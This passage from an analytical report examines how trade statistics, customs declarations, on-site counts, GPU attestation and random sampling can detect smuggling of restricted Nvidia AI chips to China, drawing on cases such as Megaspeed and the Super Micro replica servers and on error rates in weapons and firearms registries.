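| Held in or forwarded from a free zone | −50 |
| Entered by Malaysian importers as parts | −55 |
| **Expected Malaysian imports** | **890** |
| Recorded Malaysian imports | 880 |
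| **Unexplained difference** | **10** |

The unexplained gap is 1 percent of the trade, which is a good result for statistics of this kind but could still represent 220 to 290 missing GPUs. The free zone is also a weak explanation for the $50 million of servers. They dropped out of the Malaysian records for an ordinary reason, but a free zone is where a smuggler would want to change the labels and the destination. An auditor should trace those goods to the next border before treating them as accounted for.

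Reexports cause larger gaps. Statistical offices generally record imports by the country where the goods were made, and exports by the last destination the exporter knows of. Suppose an American company buys Taiwanese servers and ships them from California to Malaysia. The United States records an export to Malaysia, while Malaysia records an import from Taiwan. Malaysia's recorded imports from the United States then fall short of American recorded exports to Malaysia, and its recorded imports from Taiwan exceed Taiwan's recorded exports to Malaysia, although every declaration is correct.

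A mirror comparison, which checks one country's export records against another's import records, can only reveal a false declaration made at one of the two borders but not the other. If a smuggler declares H100 servers as cheap "network equipment" both on leaving Malaysia and on reaching Hong Kong, the two countries' statistics match. Comparing either country's statistics with a chip registry would at least show that chips registered in Malaysia had no matching machines there, if someone counted the machines.

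### How much diversion the totals could reveal

Analysts can also look for unusual flows without a trading partner's figures, such as a sudden rise in a small country's imports of servers. However, a diversion stands out in a single month only if it is large relative to the normal variation in imports. Suppose a country typically imports $2 billion of servers a month, with a standard deviation of about $300 million. If a network brings in an extra $100 million a month for onward shipment to China, the increase is only a third of a standard deviation, so no single month looks odd.

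Averaging over n months shrinks the random variation to $300 million ÷ √n. For the extra $100 million to reach twice that size, a common threshold for taking a change seriously,

100 = 2 × 300 ÷ √n, so √n = 6 and n = 36 months.

By then the network would have moved hardware worth $3.6 billion, or 80,000 to 103,000 GPUs. The calculation is also generous, because it assumes that legitimate imports stay level for three years. Trade in AI servers has been growing so fast that imports for a new data centre can look the same as imports through a new smuggling route.

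Trade totals also produce false alarms. An analyst who watches four tariff codes in 30 countries has 120 series to check each month. If ordinary variation follows a bell curve, about 2.3 percent of them will exceed their average by more than two standard deviations by chance, which means nearly three alarms a month even if there is no smuggling. Trade totals can suggest which countries' declarations to read, but they are a poor basis for accusing anyone. The declarations contain much better evidence.

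### The C4ADS shipments

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, published a study of such declarations on 9 September. It combined Southeast Asian trade data with Chinese government records and company registers, and identified 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total.

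The 50 shipments were worth $268,000 each on average. At $35,000 to $45,000 per GPU, that is six or seven GPUs per shipment, close to the contents of a single server, and 300 to 380 in total. The number would be higher if some were older models such as the A100, which sold for much less, but all the hardware would still fit in one small room. The trade in AI chips through Southeast Asia was worth billions of dollars over the same period, so nobody could have found the shipments' combined $13.4 million in a monthly total.

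C4ADS also searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026. It found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. They bought the chips as part of much larger contracts, through companies without credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

These records are valuable because they come from the chips' destination. A registry filled in by American and Taiwanese sellers has no entry for a Chinese university, so a purchase record there is independent of everything the sellers wrote. The trade data allow a similar check using company names. An auditor could search the registry for the exporter named on each of the 50 declarations. If the exporter is a listed holder, it should have reported the transfer. If it isn't, someone earlier in the chain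 sold it the chips without reporting the sale. This check doesn't require serial numbers, but it identifies a company rather than a particular chip.

C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly, and it considers its figures almost certainly too low. That seems right, since the count misses any smuggler who writes "computer parts" on the form. The 50 shipments are also an unusual sample, because they came from people who named a restricted product on a declaration to Hong Kong or China, either through ignorance or because they did not expect anyone to read it. Larger and more careful networks may use different routes, so the shares of Vietnam, India and Malaysia in this sample are weak evidence of their shares in diversion overall. Some entries could also have innocent explanations, such as a faulty card sent for repair, which a matching return authorisation would confirm.

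### When the paperwork was in order

Prosecutors have described several shipments whose declarations would have passed a simple comparison. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) summarises three that relate to export documents.

- In Los Angeles, shipments had labels for Malaysia or Singapore and paperwork that appeared valid when they left. Neither destination needed a licence at the time.
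- In Tampa, prosecutors allege that a company called Janford Realtor acted as the buyer of GPUs bound for China. It had never completed a property deal.
- In Houston, a US warehouse allegedly removed Nvidia's markings and put on the label of a brand that did not exist, SANDKYAN.

Each case points to a different test. Only later records could expose the Los Angeles shipments, for example through a missing Malaysian import declaration or an installation that nobody could find. Janford's name was suspicious in itself. BIS's 2025 guidance tells exporters to be wary of consignees whose business doesn't need large numbers of AI chips, such as freight forwarders and mail centres. It also recommends asking for the installation address, which the export filing omits. In Houston, a search of the description field for Nvidia's name would miss the falsely branded goods, but their value per kilogram might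 still have revealed them.

Taiwan's largest known case involves newer hardware. Prosecutors in Keelung alleged in an indictment on 24 August 2026 that 74 of 130 B300 servers entered China, EconoTimes reports. If each server held eight GPUs, 592 GPUs went to China and 448 did not. It is not clear which record first failed to match. Because the network allegedly sent on only part of what it bought, a check for whether the buyer had received any B300 servers would have found some. Only a full count would have revealed the shortfall of 74.

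On 15 October 2026, Malaysian customs officers stopped another shipment, of 30 servers with advanced AI chips, in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur International Airport, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. The servers had come from one Asian country and were bound for another, but officials named neither. Customs suspected that a smuggling network was using Malaysia as a transit hub. Here, too, it is unclear whether a document, a tip-off or a physical search prompted the seizure, so the case does not show that comparing records works.

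The airport seizure offers a check on the price method. Officials valued the 30 servers at 49.5 million ringgit, about $12 million. Dividing that by $35,000 to $45,000 per GPU, a range that suits H100 servers, gives 270 to 340 GPUs. If the servers had the usual eight GPUs each, the true number was 240 and the price was about $50,000 per GPU. The H100 price range overstates the count for more expensive servers.

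If the 30 servers had left the free zone on schedule, they might never have entered Malaysia's import statistics. The sending country would have recorded an export to either Malaysia or the next stop, depending on what the sender declared. If the sender had declared Malaysia, a mirror comparison would have shown $12 million missing from Malaysia's imports, which an analyst could easily have attributed to free-zone trade.

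### The licence and reporting rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 fills part of the gap left by shipments from Taiwan. It tightens the presumption for foundries and requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS chose these five countries because it considers their risk of diversion higher than normal, and the Commerce Department can add others. A Taiwanese server maker that sells a rack to a Malaysian cloud company now has to apply to BIS, so the US government will have a record of a sale it might not have known about before.

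Companies are exempt if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States and someone reports the transaction. Morrison Foerster explains that the exporter, reexporter or transferor must report it, not the American company that receives the chips. This helps with reconciliation because the registry entry would come from the holder and the report from the seller, so an auditor would have two accounts of the same delivery.

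In principle, every new restricted chip in the five countries should therefore have either a licence or a report behind it. Suppose customs officers in one of them identify 5,000 AI servers among a quarter's imports, with these invented figures for the American records:

5,000 imported − 3,000 licensed − 1,900 reported − 60 already on the way when the rule began = 40 unexplained.

The rule protects qualifying shipments of servers already on the way for only 30 days. An auditor could ask the importers of the last 40 servers for their licence numbers. Before the rule, there was no American figure to subtract.

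An export licence sets the maximum a company may ship, and companies often ship less. For goods shipped from the United States, BIS can add up the export filings that cite the licence number. It has no such filings for goods shipped from Taiwan, so it needs the exporter's own shipping records. It can make reporting these records a condition of the licence.

It is not yet clear whether the reports for American-owned companies must include serial numbers. BIS publishes the instructions under the name "Exclusion Note Submission" and warns that they may change. If the reports give only the model, quantity and recipient, as the foundry reports do, an auditor can compare totals for each company and country with the registry. If they list serial numbers, they would form a small registry of new deliveries to American companies in five countries. An auditor could then also tell whether a server seized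 in Shanghai had first gone to one of those companies or to a buyer with a licence.

The rule's other main control covers how chips are used. A supplier needs a licence to send chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million, at one site or across several linked ones, which is roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 each. If a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator must apply for a licence. If the centre was already serving them, the owner or operator has 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027.

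Neither customs data nor a registry that lists only holders and locations can reveal a breach of this control. To help detect one, the registry would need to record the licence that covers each site's customers, and an auditor would have to compare that entry with the operator's rental contracts.

BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. It already requires serial numbers for thermal cameras, so asking for them in the exclusion reports would be a small addition.

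## Comparing import totals with the machines found on site

Customs records show how many GPUs a company imported, and a count at its data centres shows how many are still there. At Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company whose founder has links to the Shanghai site in the Gigabyte case, the count is far smaller than the import total. In a case involving Super Micro's servers, inspectors found what looked like the expected machines, but US prosecutors allege that they were replicas.

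### The gap at Megaspeed

Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, says the company won Nvidia's stamp of approval within four days of its creation and went on to become Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs between 2023 and 2025. Nvidia has catalogued equipment equal to some 86,000. The difference is

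136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 GPUs,

or 37 percent of the imports. At the average declared value of about $34,000, those GPUs would be worth $1.7 billion. They would fill 6,250 servers of eight GPUs or nearly 700 racks of 72.

Neither figure is exact. The import total is a minimum, because a search of trade records can miss shipments with vague descriptions. Nvidia's total covers only what the company catalogued, and Nvidia does not appear to have published a cut-off date or a list of sites. The phrase "equal to" also suggests that someone converted servers or racks into GPUs, which may have introduced errors.

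The comparison also uses only counts, so it gives a net difference. If Megaspeed bought 5,000 of the catalogued GPUs from local sellers, those GPUs would not appear among its imports, and the number of imported GPUs without a known location would rise to 55,000.

### What could account for 50,000 GPUs

The gap could have several innocent explanations, or it could result from diversion. The table shows how large each cause would have to be to account for the whole gap by itself.

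| Explanation | What it would take to account for all 50,000 | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| They arrived after Nvidia's count | Up to 13 months of imports at the average rate | Dated delivery notes |
| They are in storage | 6,250 boxed servers, weighing about 800 tonnes | Warehouse receipts, then a visit |
| They run at a site that Nvidia did not count | A load of more than 60 megawatts | Electricity bills |
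| Trade records include them at two borders | 50,000 of the 86,000 catalogued GPUs crossing a second border | Serial numbers on both packing lists |
| Trade records count each Blackwell GPU as two | 50,000 Blackwell GPUs | Model numbers |
| Megaspeed returned or lawfully resold them | More than a third of everything it imported | Receipts from the supplier or buyer |
| Someone diverted them | Thousands of servers reaching barred users or places | Export declarations, purchase records in China |

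Timing is probably the simplest explanation for a large part of the gap. The 13-month figure is based on imports arriving evenly over three years. Megaspeed was a new company that grew quickly, so it probably imported much more in the later months. A count made only a few months before the end of the trade data could therefore have missed tens of thousands of GPUs.

Double counting is a plausible explanation for a smaller share of the discrepancy. Megaspeed has subsidiaries in Malaysia and Indonesia, and a GPU that entered one country on a baseboard and later moved to the other in a finished server would appear twice in a regional total. Blackwell GPUs could also be miscounted because each contains two dies. Nvidia added to the confusion in 2025 by announcing a future rack under a name that counted each die as a GPU.

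The electricity test is useful because the evidence comes from the utility, which has no stake in the chips. An eight-GPU H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 6,250 of them would need more than 60 megawatts, not counting cooling. A utility that supplied that much power would have billing records. If Megaspeed said the servers were in storage, there would be no electricity use to check, but a warehouse holding 800 tonnes of servers should be easy to visit.

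More than one of these causes could apply, and some GPUs could still have been diverted. If innocent causes explain 90 percent of the gap, the remaining 5,000 GPUs would be worth about $170 million. The Blackwell rack reported in Shanghai would account for only 72 GPUs, even if an investigation traced it to Megaspeed.

### The replies, the Malaysian inquiry and the census

Nvidia said in October 2025 that it had visited several Megaspeed sites and found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted its products. That statement can be true while the gap remains, because a visit confirms which machines are at the site but provides little evidence about machines that should be somewhere else.

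Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On 12 November 2026 it said it had cooperated with US inspections and took export control laws seriously, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). It had also hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and independently verify its compliance practices. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* describes the aim as accounting for all of the company's restricted GPUs.

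A day later, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was running its own check with customs on whether anyone had re-exported chips imported by SpeedMatrix, Megaspeed's local unit, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). The ministry was responding to allegations that the unit may have helped deliver restricted chips to China. It also stressed that it had never cleared either company, according to The Star's *Miti says it has never cleared Megaspeed or subsidiary Speedmatrix* (2026), and tightened its checks on re-exports of AI chips.

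Customs can compare SpeedMatrix's import declarations with any export declarations for the same goods. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export high-performance AI chips of American origin, so a lawful re-export after that date should have left a second record. A smuggler would probably have declared something else or nothing. So even if officials find no declared re-exports, they will still need to subtract the number of machines on site from the number imported before they can say the chips stayed in Malaysia.

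As of early December 2026, neither the ministry nor Megaspeed appears to have published a result. The 50,000 GPUs are still a discrepancy because nobody has publicly checked the ordinary explanations.

The law firm's census would be more useful if the firm asked the server makers for the serial numbers of everything they sold to the group, and then looked for each machine. If it only lists what it finds in Megaspeed's halls, it will improve on Nvidia's count of 86,000 but leave the gap between that count and the import total unexplained. The firm would need to count all the sites on the same day, or seal the machines it had already counted, so that nobody could move equipment from one hall to the next. Because Megaspeed pays the law firm, the result would be more persuasive if the firm published its method and let an outsider repeat part of the count.

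The machines may soon be harder to count. DayOne Data Centers cut ties with the Malaysian company SpeedMatrix after the United States put it on a trade blacklist, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026), published on 3 December. If SpeedMatrix has servers in DayOne's buildings, someone will have to move them. An inventory taken before the move would record their last known location, and DayOne's records of power use and deliveries could show how many had been running there.

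### Super Micro and the replica servers

A federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment on 19 March 2026 against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro allegedly delivered the servers through Taiwan, after which a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and they went on to buyers in China.

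Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At the earlier price range of $280,000 to $360,000 per eight-GPU server, the purchases would come to 6,900 to 8,900 servers and the shipments to 1,400 to 1,800. The true numbers may be lower because some of the servers held newer, more expensive GPUs.

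The growth in orders was unusual. Company-1 had ranked 11th among Super Micro's customers in fiscal 2024, with $99.7 million in revenue, according to Fortune (2026). As the purchases increased, Super Micro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and started audits, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, which made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

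EconoTimes reports that the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the team saw non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. According to the Department of Justice, the defendants staged thousands of these replicas in all.

Some of the replicas were allegedly used again that December, when the US Commerce Department sent an officer to check that exported servers were where they should be. Before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly moved serial-number labels onto replicas and their boxes while surveillance cameras recorded them. Sun then made false statements to the officer, according to the indictment, and allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm, according to EconoTimes. The Justice Department calls the staging an attempt to pass the inspection, but that description doesn't show whether the officer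 believed it.

If the allegations are true, a reconciliation of Company-1's records would have gone smoothly at almost every step.

| Record | What an auditor would have seen | What prosecutors allege |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase orders | Company-1 buying servers for itself | Liaw and Chang arranged the orders for customers in China |
| Delivery records | Servers arriving at Company-1 | The servers arrived and then left in unmarked boxes |
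| Leases | Enough space to house the servers | The leases were false |
| Count on site | 2,107 servers | The machines were replicas |
| Serial numbers | Labels in Super Micro's format on the machines | Conspirators had moved labels onto replicas |

Company-1 or someone working with it supplied, arranged or staged all of this evidence. A request for electricity bills would have added records from an outside party, the electricity supplier. If 2,107 servers were running at 10 kilowatts each, they would draw about 21 megawatts. Boxed servers draw no power, but a company that keeps hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of fast-ageing hardware in boxes should have a good explanation, and an auditor can ask when it plans to switch the machines on.

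It is also unclear which deliveries the 2,107 servers were meant to cover. If the price range above is about right, they were roughly a quarter to a third of what Company-1 bought over the two years. Even if the count was genuine, thousands more servers would still have had to be located elsewhere.

### Where the defendants stand

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts covering conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November, but Reuters and Bloomberg had reported the plea a month earlier.

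| Person or company | Position as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sun | Pleaded guilty; under home detention in New York; must give information and testimony if prosecutors ask; sentencing due on 8 September 2027 |
| Liaw | Pleaded not guilty; has left Super Micro's board; due in court on 3 May 2027 |
| Chang | Has not appeared in court; lives in Taiwan, according to prosecutors, who consider him at large |
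| Super Micro | Not a defendant |

Sun's plea establishes his guilt on the four counts, but it doesn't prove the allegations against Liaw or Chang, who are presumed innocent. A guilty plea to conspiracy also doesn't necessarily confirm every detail in the indictment. Super Micro has cut ties with all three men. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that the company said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme and that it was working with investigators.

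### Labels and running chips

If someone moves a serial-number label, it no longer identifies the original machine. An identifier that an inspector reads from a running chip is much harder to move, because the chip has to be present and working for the inspector to read it.

At the prices above, 2,107 real servers would be worth roughly $590 million to $760 million. If a convincing replica cost $5,000, the full set would cost about $10.5 million, less than 2 percent of the value of the real servers. To pass an electronic test, a replica would need a genuine GPU with the right identity, which is the part the smuggler wanted to sell.

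| Test | What would pass it |
|---|---|
| Count the boxes | Empty boxes of the right size |
| Read the labels | A replica with a moved or copied label |
| Open the case and look | A replica with convincing boards, or boards with dead chips |
| Switch the server on and read its GPUs' serial numbers | Software altered to report false numbers |
| Make each GPU sign a fresh challenge | The genuine GPU, or a live connection to it |

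Reading serial numbers with Nvidia's nvidia-smi tool takes seconds once the server is running. The inspector should boot the server from a drive they brought, since the owner could have altered the installed software. The inspector then follows the matching steps described earlier, using a list from the server maker rather than the owner.

The signed challenge closes most of the remaining loopholes. In the H100 and later data-centre GPUs, Nvidia stores a private key that is unique to the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key. The test has four steps:

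1. The inspector's laptop picks a new random number and sends it to the GPU.
2. The GPU signs the number with its private key and returns the signature.
3. The laptop checks the signature against the public key in the chip's certificate, and checks that Nvidia signed the certificate.
4. The inspector looks up which module has that key and who is supposed to hold it.

A recorded response from an earlier test would fail, because the random number is different each time. The last step works only if Nvidia or the module's manufacturer kept a record linking each key to a serial number. Some GPUs may also need to be restarted in a special security mode before they can respond.

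A cheat could still relay the challenge. The server in the warehouse would pass the random number over the internet to the real GPU in China and display the signature that came back. The inspector can prevent this by disconnecting the server from every network, including wireless links. The inspector can also time the reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and Kuala Lumpur is about 3,750 kilometres from Shanghai, so the round trip would delay a relayed answer by at least 37 milliseconds. To detect the delay, the inspector would need to know how long the GPU normally takes to sign. A relay to a building next door would add too little delay to notice.

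Electronic tests are harder to run in a warehouse because an eight-GPU server needs a heavy-duty power supply, and many Blackwell racks also need liquid cooling. An inspector can instead test a few machines on a bench with suitable power. A regulator could also ask owners to report any machine that stays in its box for more than, say, three months, so inspectors know in advance where they will need a bench.

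Continuous monitoring would spare inspectors some of these visits. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software could supply regular readings from running GPUs at neoclouds. But a server sends no readings while it is in a box or after a new owner has removed the software, so someone still has to check in person when readings stop.

### How many machines to test

Testing every GPU in a large fleet would take a long time, but a random sample can give strong evidence. The calculation is the same as for the random inspections in the CNAS registry plan, with false machines in place of smuggled chips. If a share p of the machines are false, n random tests find at least one with probability

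1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 5 percent of the machines are false and the inspector tests 59,

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ = 1 − 0.048 ≈ 0.95,

so the inspector has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The number of tests rises quickly as the false share falls.

| Share of false machines | Tests for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 5 |
| 20 percent | 14 |
| 10 percent | 29 |
| 5 percent | 59 |
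| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |

The formula does not depend on the size of the fleet. If the same share of machines is false, 59 tests give the same chance of finding one among 10,000 machines as among 136,000, which makes sampling especially attractive for large sites. For small sites the formula slightly overstates the number of tests needed, because an inspector who sets tested machines aside has fewer left to choose from. Among 2,107 servers with 105 false ones, 58 tests are enough. The correction becomes large when only a handful are false. If two of the 2,107 are replicas, the inspector has to test 1,636 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

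### Conditions for the sample and the test

The formula assumes that the test exposes every false machine it meets. Suppose it exposes only a share d of them. The chance of finding at least one then falls to

1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ.

If 5 percent of machines are false and a test detects a false machine only half the time, 59 tests give a 78 percent chance of finding at least one, instead of 95 percent. The inspector needs 119 tests to get back to 95 percent. A label check cannot detect a replica with a convincing label (d = 0), however many labels the inspector reads. If every server had been such a replica, reading all 2,107 labels would have found nothing, but switching on a single server would have been enough to detect the replacement.

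The inspector, not the owner, has to pick the machines, and every machine must have the same chance of selection. Testing the servers nearest the door is a poor method because an owner who expects a visit will put genuine ones there. Picking whole groups is also risky. Suppose the warehouse has 20 equal aisles and all the false servers, 5 percent of the total, are in one of them. An inspector who picks one aisle at random and tests all 105 or so servers in it has only a 5 percent chance of finding the false ones. Testing 59 servers picked at random from the whole building would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

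An owner who gets the list of 59 serial numbers a week before the visit may have time to borrow those machines back. The inspector should draw the numbers after arriving and stop equipment from entering or leaving until the tests are over.

If an owner says that a selected server is out for repair, the inspector should record a failure until the owner produces the server or the repair centre confirms it is there. If the inspector checked the next server on the list instead, the owner could hide missing servers by claiming they were out for repair. A server can also have, for example, two working GPUs and six empty or dead positions, so the test has to cover all the GPUs in each selected server.

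Fifty-nine clean results make it unlikely that 5 percent or more of a site's machines are false, since such a site would produce 59 clean results less than 5 percent of the time. The false share could still be smaller, and in a fleet of 136,000 GPUs, a share just under 5 percent could mean more than 6,000 missing chips. To rule out losses as small as 0.1 percent, or 136 GPUs, an inspector would need the 2,995 tests in the table, a serious but feasible job for a fleet worth billions of dollars.

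The list an inspector samples from matters as much as the number of tests. At Megaspeed, an inspector who sampled from the 86,000 GPUs that Nvidia catalogued would probably find nearly all of them in place, because Nvidia had already found them. The other 50,000 imported GPUs could not be picked. If the inspector sampled from all 136,000 imports instead, and those 50,000 were all missing, each pick would have a 37 percent chance of being a missing GPU. Seven picks would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one.

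Customs records cannot supply that list because they contain no serial numbers, but the server makers that sold to Megaspeed should be able to. Asking Megaspeed to show seven machines would take far less time than counting them all. If all seven turned up and passed an electronic test, it would be hard to believe that 50,000 GPUs were missing, and investigators could look for errors in the trade data instead.

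## How often honest records are wrong

An investigator who finds a gap between two records needs to know how often such gaps appear when nobody has diverted anything. No one appears to have published a measured rate for AI chips and servers. *Top 8 Inventory Accuracy Risks in Hardware ITAM* (2026), from the inventory-software vendor AssetVue, says that most hardware-tracking systems display accuracy in the high 90s, but warns that what is on the data-centre floor often differs from the records. MCIM, another vendor, advertises that it found and corrected a 65 percent error rate in one large data centre's equipment records. Neither figure is much use without a sample and a definition of error. The University of Minnesota's *Assess IT Asset Management (ITAM) Data Quality* sets a target that more than 90 percent of computers in use should have an assigned user. A chip registry that only just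 met that standard would lack a named holder for almost one chip in ten.

Better evidence comes from records of weapons, firearms and shop stock. The figures are comparable only if they count late, missing and false entries separately. A late entry is correct but arrives after the deadline. A missing entry leaves a real item, or a required check, out of the database. A false entry contradicts the facts, for example by listing a working chip as scrapped. Late entries usually correct themselves, but a false entry can survive for years because the database looks complete.

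### Weapons sent to Ukraine

The US Defense Department keeps a database of sensitive weapons it has supplied to other countries, with a row for each serial number. The rules call for an inventory of every weapon within 90 days and once a year after that. Of the systems with published figures, this one is probably the most like a chip registry, because the items are expensive, end up abroad, and sometimes pass from one foreign owner to another.

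The Department of Defense inspector general's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) found that 87 percent of the weapons in Ukraine were "delinquent" in February 2023, meaning that the database had no inventory of them by the deadline. The rate had fallen to 12 percent by May 2024, according to the inspector general's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024). These figures measure late checks, not false entries, because a delinquent weapon may still be exactly where it should be.

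For the first review, DoD OIG also examined a sample of 174 weapons that staff had added to the database between October 2022 and February 2023:

- 144 (83 percent) had entered the database 4 to 27 days after their transfer to Ukraine;
- 73 (42 percent) had the wrong date for their next inventory;
- 39 (22 percent) had no inventory by American or Ukrainian staff;
- 14 barcode scans had never reached the database.

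The software had miscalculated the inventory dates, so it could flag a weapon that was not overdue for inventory or miss one that was. An auditor who relied on the flags would have been investigating software errors.

This sample was drawn from the database, so it could not show how many weapons the database had left out. A separate comparison with the Army's lists showed that, as of February 2023, the database was missing more than half of the Stinger gripstocks (the reusable part of a missile launcher) that Ukraine had received. The Army had emailed some of the serial numbers in March 2022, but the database team overlooked the message and entered them 14 months later. Other gripstocks were listed on paper receipts that nobody had typed in.

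The DoD OIG follow-up found that staff recorded direct deliveries more reliably than weapons that other countries had passed on. In a sample of recent deliveries, staff had entered 137 of the 141 direct ones (97 percent) within 45 days. In a sample of 175 weapons from third countries, 52 (30 percent) had no inventory data, and staff had entered 50 (29 percent) retroactively. The people responsible for the records often did not know about the transfers. Of 13 American offices in the sending countries, only two consistently heard about actual shipments. A chip registry would probably have the same weakness when one foreign company resells chips to another.

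Some entries were false. Ukrainian forces had reported 421 weapons as lost, destroyed or used up, then listed them as on hand in a later inventory. The database also included Stinger missiles that a partner country had permission to send to Ukraine. An American office there believed the country had never sent them. A registry that took its entries from export licences could likewise list chips that were never shipped. The department has blacked out the total number of weapons, so outsiders cannot calculate an error rate from these cases.

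Losses took longer to record than arrivals. Five Ukrainian loss reports from the winter of 2022–23, covering 44 night-vision devices, came an average of 246 days after the loss. Chip owners might be just as slow to report scrapped modules, because nobody is waiting for those reports in the way that a seller waits to be paid for a delivery.

The first review did not investigate diversion. USAID OIG's *Lead IG Report to the U.S. Congress* (2026) covers the quarter to June 2026, when US European Command reported that the department had found no credible evidence of illicit diversion or misuse. Incomplete inventories weaken that evidence. Still, the known causes of the database's thousands of gaps were combat, overwork and poor communication.

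These rates come from wartime, so they are a poor forecast for data centres, where machines mostly stay put and software can read their serial numbers in seconds. The difference between direct deliveries and onward transfers is more likely to apply to data centres too.

### The register of restricted firearms

American law requires the registration of machine guns, silencers and certain other weapons, and the government must approve each transfer in advance. Possessing an unregistered one can lead to ten years in prison. In November 2006 the register listed 1,906,786 weapons, about as many items as a large chip registry might hold.

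For DOJ OIG's *National Firearms Registration and Transfer Record* (2007), the Justice Department's inspector general surveyed 299 of the inspectors who compare the register with dealers' stock. Of these, 46.5 percent said they found a mismatch always or most of the time. That is a rate per inspection, from memory, and it can overstate how many individual records are wrong. If each record is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, an inspection of k weapons finds at least one mismatch with probability

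1 − (1 − e)ᵏ.

The survey is compatible with very different error rates per record. Half of all inspections would find a mismatch if each dealer had 100 weapons and 0.7 percent of records were wrong, or if each had ten weapons and about 7 percent were wrong.

About 44 percent of the inspectors said the register was at fault always or most of the time, and only 2 percent said the same of the dealer. Dealers could settle most mismatches on the spot by producing their paperwork, but about one in four needed research by the register's staff. That research was slow. In March 2007 the staff had a backlog of 61 discrepancy reports, and some errors were still in the register at the dealer's next inspection, perhaps three years later.

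Federal agents who asked about a particular weapon had a much better experience than the inspectors, and none of those DOJ OIG interviewed believed they had ever received a wrong answer. Staff searched for the agents under every available detail of the weapon and the suspect and read the results one by one, while the inspectors got lists generated by a program. If the same is true of chip records, tracing one seized server will be more reliable than comparing two lists of a million serial numbers.

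The firearms register is a good model for the legal side of a chip registry because it covers long-lived items and reporting is compulsory. But its staff were typing from paper forms into software that nobody had modified since 1997, so a chip registry should easily achieve a lower error rate.

### Shop stock

*Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (2008), by DeHoratius and Raman, found errors in 65 percent of nearly 370,000 stock records from 37 stores of one retailer. RGIS, a stocktaking company, describes a study of about 100 stores and a million product lines in which the records for around 60 percent of the lines were wrong.

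These rates are much higher than the others because the unit is different. A shop's record gives the quantity of one product in one store, so a single lost bottle makes it wrong. If a product has had 40 sales and deliveries since the last count, and staff record each one incorrectly 2.6 percent of the time, there is a 65 percent chance of at least one mistake. Shoplifting also makes records wrong. These rates are therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of a list with one row per chip, but a registry that records only "512 GPUs at site A" could have the same problem as the shops.

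In the study that RGIS describes, the overstated lines were too high by 6.6 units on average and the understated ones too low by 6.0. If both kinds were equally common, the store's total would be off by only 0.3 units for each wrong line, so checking only the total would miss nearly all the errors. DeHoratius and Raman found that differences between product categories accounted for 26.4 percent of the variation in accuracy, and differences between stores for only 2.7 percent. By analogy, an auditor should measure error rates separately for loose accelerator cards and complete racks before comparing one data centre with another.

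### What goes wrong, and how many chips it affects

Barcode scanners prevent typing mistakes but cause other errors. DoD OIG's *The DoD Should Analyze the Use of Barcode Scanners for Conducting Inventories* (2024) reports at least 12 cases in which one scan produced ten serial numbers. Many barcodes on older night-vision devices were worn or missing. At one Ukrainian depot, inspectors had to unpack damaged weapons because the serial numbers on the containers did not match the contents. Staff then had to enter the scans in the main database one record at a time.

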